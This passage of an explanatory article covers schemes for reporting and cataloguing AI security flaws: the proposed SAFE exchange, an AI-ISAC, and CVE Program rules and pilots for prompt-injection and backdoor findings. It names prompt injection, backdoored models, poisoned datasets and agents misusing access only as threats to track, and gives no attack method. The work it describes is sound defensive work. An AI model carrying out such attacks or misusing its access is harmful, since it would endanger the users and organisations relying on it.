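Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a similar plan, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). More than 120 technology organisations in NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance published the plan on 4 August 2026. Companies would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI to the exchange, which would analyse them and publish guidance, and possibly tests and detection rules. Under the draft, no single supplier could control the findings.

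Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs supports SAFE because, when an agent misuses access it shouldn't have had, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". He expects the most valuable reports to concern near misses, which companies currently have little reason to publish. Confidentiality should encourage companies to report, but it means a clinic might receive general advice without learning that its own assistant was involved, although the draft calls for timely notice to affected organisations. SAFE was still a proposal in August, and its backers were inviting others to help write the guidelines.

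The US government has a similar plan, which has moved slowly. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), a body through which organisations exchange warnings about attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

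Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA could cite only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date for the AI information-sharing centre. IT-ISAC, the existing centre for the information technology industry, had already proposed a quicker option. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* favours, as its title suggests, using the centres that companies already belong to.

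Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (15 January 2026) argues for building on the CVE Program instead. The security company wants a catalogue that also covers harmful components, such as models with hidden backdoors and poisoned datasets. This makes sense for those components, because each is a particular file that a defender can identify and delete. It would do little about prompt injection, which works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

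Palo Alto Networks also overstates the gap when it places AI systems outside the CVE Program's traditional scope. The rules forbid CNAs from refusing an ID solely because a product uses AI, and CNAs have assigned IDs to many flaws in AI products. In January, the company was discussing its ideas with the programme and others in the industry, but the August revision of the CVE rules made no change specific to AI.

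Among existing catalogues, Keller mentions MITRE's ATLAS, which describes the techniques attackers use against AI systems, and the AI Vulnerability Database, which is building a taxonomy of AI failures at different stages of development. In October 2024, MITRE launched a scheme for companies to share anonymised reports of AI incidents. These efforts help specialists describe attacks consistently, but Keller doesn't regard any of them as a universal registry. He advises organisations to keep their own list of AI weaknesses, including those without a CVE ID, and to expect that suppliers will never patch some of them.

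The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has drafted a manual on CVE IDs for AI agents. The CVE Program has since made the Alliance a CNA, but initially only for the Alliance's own software tools, so it can't yet assign IDs to flaws in other organisations' agents. It is organising work with existing CNAs on how to coordinate disclosure of such flaws.

### The growing number of CVE records

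New CVE entries for prompt injections would compete for attention in a rapidly growing catalogue. In June 2026, FIRST expected about 66,000 CVEs for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The main cause of the growth was AI tools that search for bugs, although some organisations had also added old records. Business Standard reports that the NVD had recorded 45,207 flaws by late July.

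Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google's monthly counts rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. On 18 November, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's total had reached 100,000. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the pace rose to roughly 16,000 a month from September, so Abdullahi's total may be counted differently.

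The danger to customers has grown more slowly than the CVE catalogue. FIRST found that only a small share of 2026's CVEs required fast action. Google counted an average of 18 newly exploited vulnerabilities a month, up from 10.5 in 2025. However, CISA's KEV catalogue had shown no increase by late July.

Prompt injection contributes very little to the total, since even a thousand more records would be about 1% of 100,000. Google tracked more than 1,500 AI-related vulnerabilities in 2026, including 782 in the frameworks that coordinate agents, and knew of only a handful that attackers had exploited. The catalogue could therefore hold an ID for every assistant with an image leak.

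There are too few people to check vulnerability reports. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE IDs by August, and that CISA's team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time. Some participants in the CVE Program's July forum had seen report volumes rise tenfold or more, and many described long, polished reports that turned out to be wrong.

A reviewer may have to run a prompt injection dozens of times to confirm that it works, and an AI tool can produce new wordings faster than anyone can compare them. If a supplier receives forty wordings as separate reports, someone has to establish that they all use the same image route. Disclosing one instance at a time is practical only if CNAs group such reports by fix before assigning IDs.

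The White House has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that it collects and checks reports of software flaws found by AI, removes duplicates and coordinates disclosure. This could spare suppliers some repeated work, but Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in software, whereas SAFE concerns failures of AI systems themselves.

The CVE Program is also giving AI companies a larger role. In April, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said they "should be better represented" in the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had temporary CNA status under the six-month pilot for frontier AI developers. The pilot ends with a formal review of its value and the work it creates.

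Some of the CVE Program's terms for the pilot would improve records for prompt injection. Participants must give each flaw a weakness type and have a person validate it. Where possible, they should suggest a fix or other protection, and answer a supplier's questions about alternatives, such as guarding against a much broader class of input. The programme also suggests asking whether the default configuration should have exposed the feature. If somebody had asked that about the invented assistant in March, the supplier might have closed all the assistant's routes at once.

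Other terms fit prompt injection less well. Participants have to identify the product by a repository or download, which a hosted assistant may not have. They also have to provide reproducible evidence, but the terms include no standard for judging an attack that works once in 20 attempts. A participant could reasonably report the success rate and the number of attempts, but reviewers would have to accept that a single failed test doesn't disprove the report.

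Under the pilot, participants such as OpenAI should assign a CVE ID to any publicly disclosed vulnerability that meets the programme's criteria, however minor, but OpenAI's policy for its own products limits IDs to important issues. OpenAI might therefore assign an ID to a small leak in a competitor's assistant but not to a similar leak in its own.

People who run the CVE programme disagree about whether it can keep up. Cerkovnik told a conference in August that it "will find a way to scale". Katie Noble, a CVE Board member who leads product security incident response at Intel, was doubtful. If Noble is right, CNAs will probably deal first with flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and a prompt injection flaw in a little-used assistant could go a long time without a CVE number.
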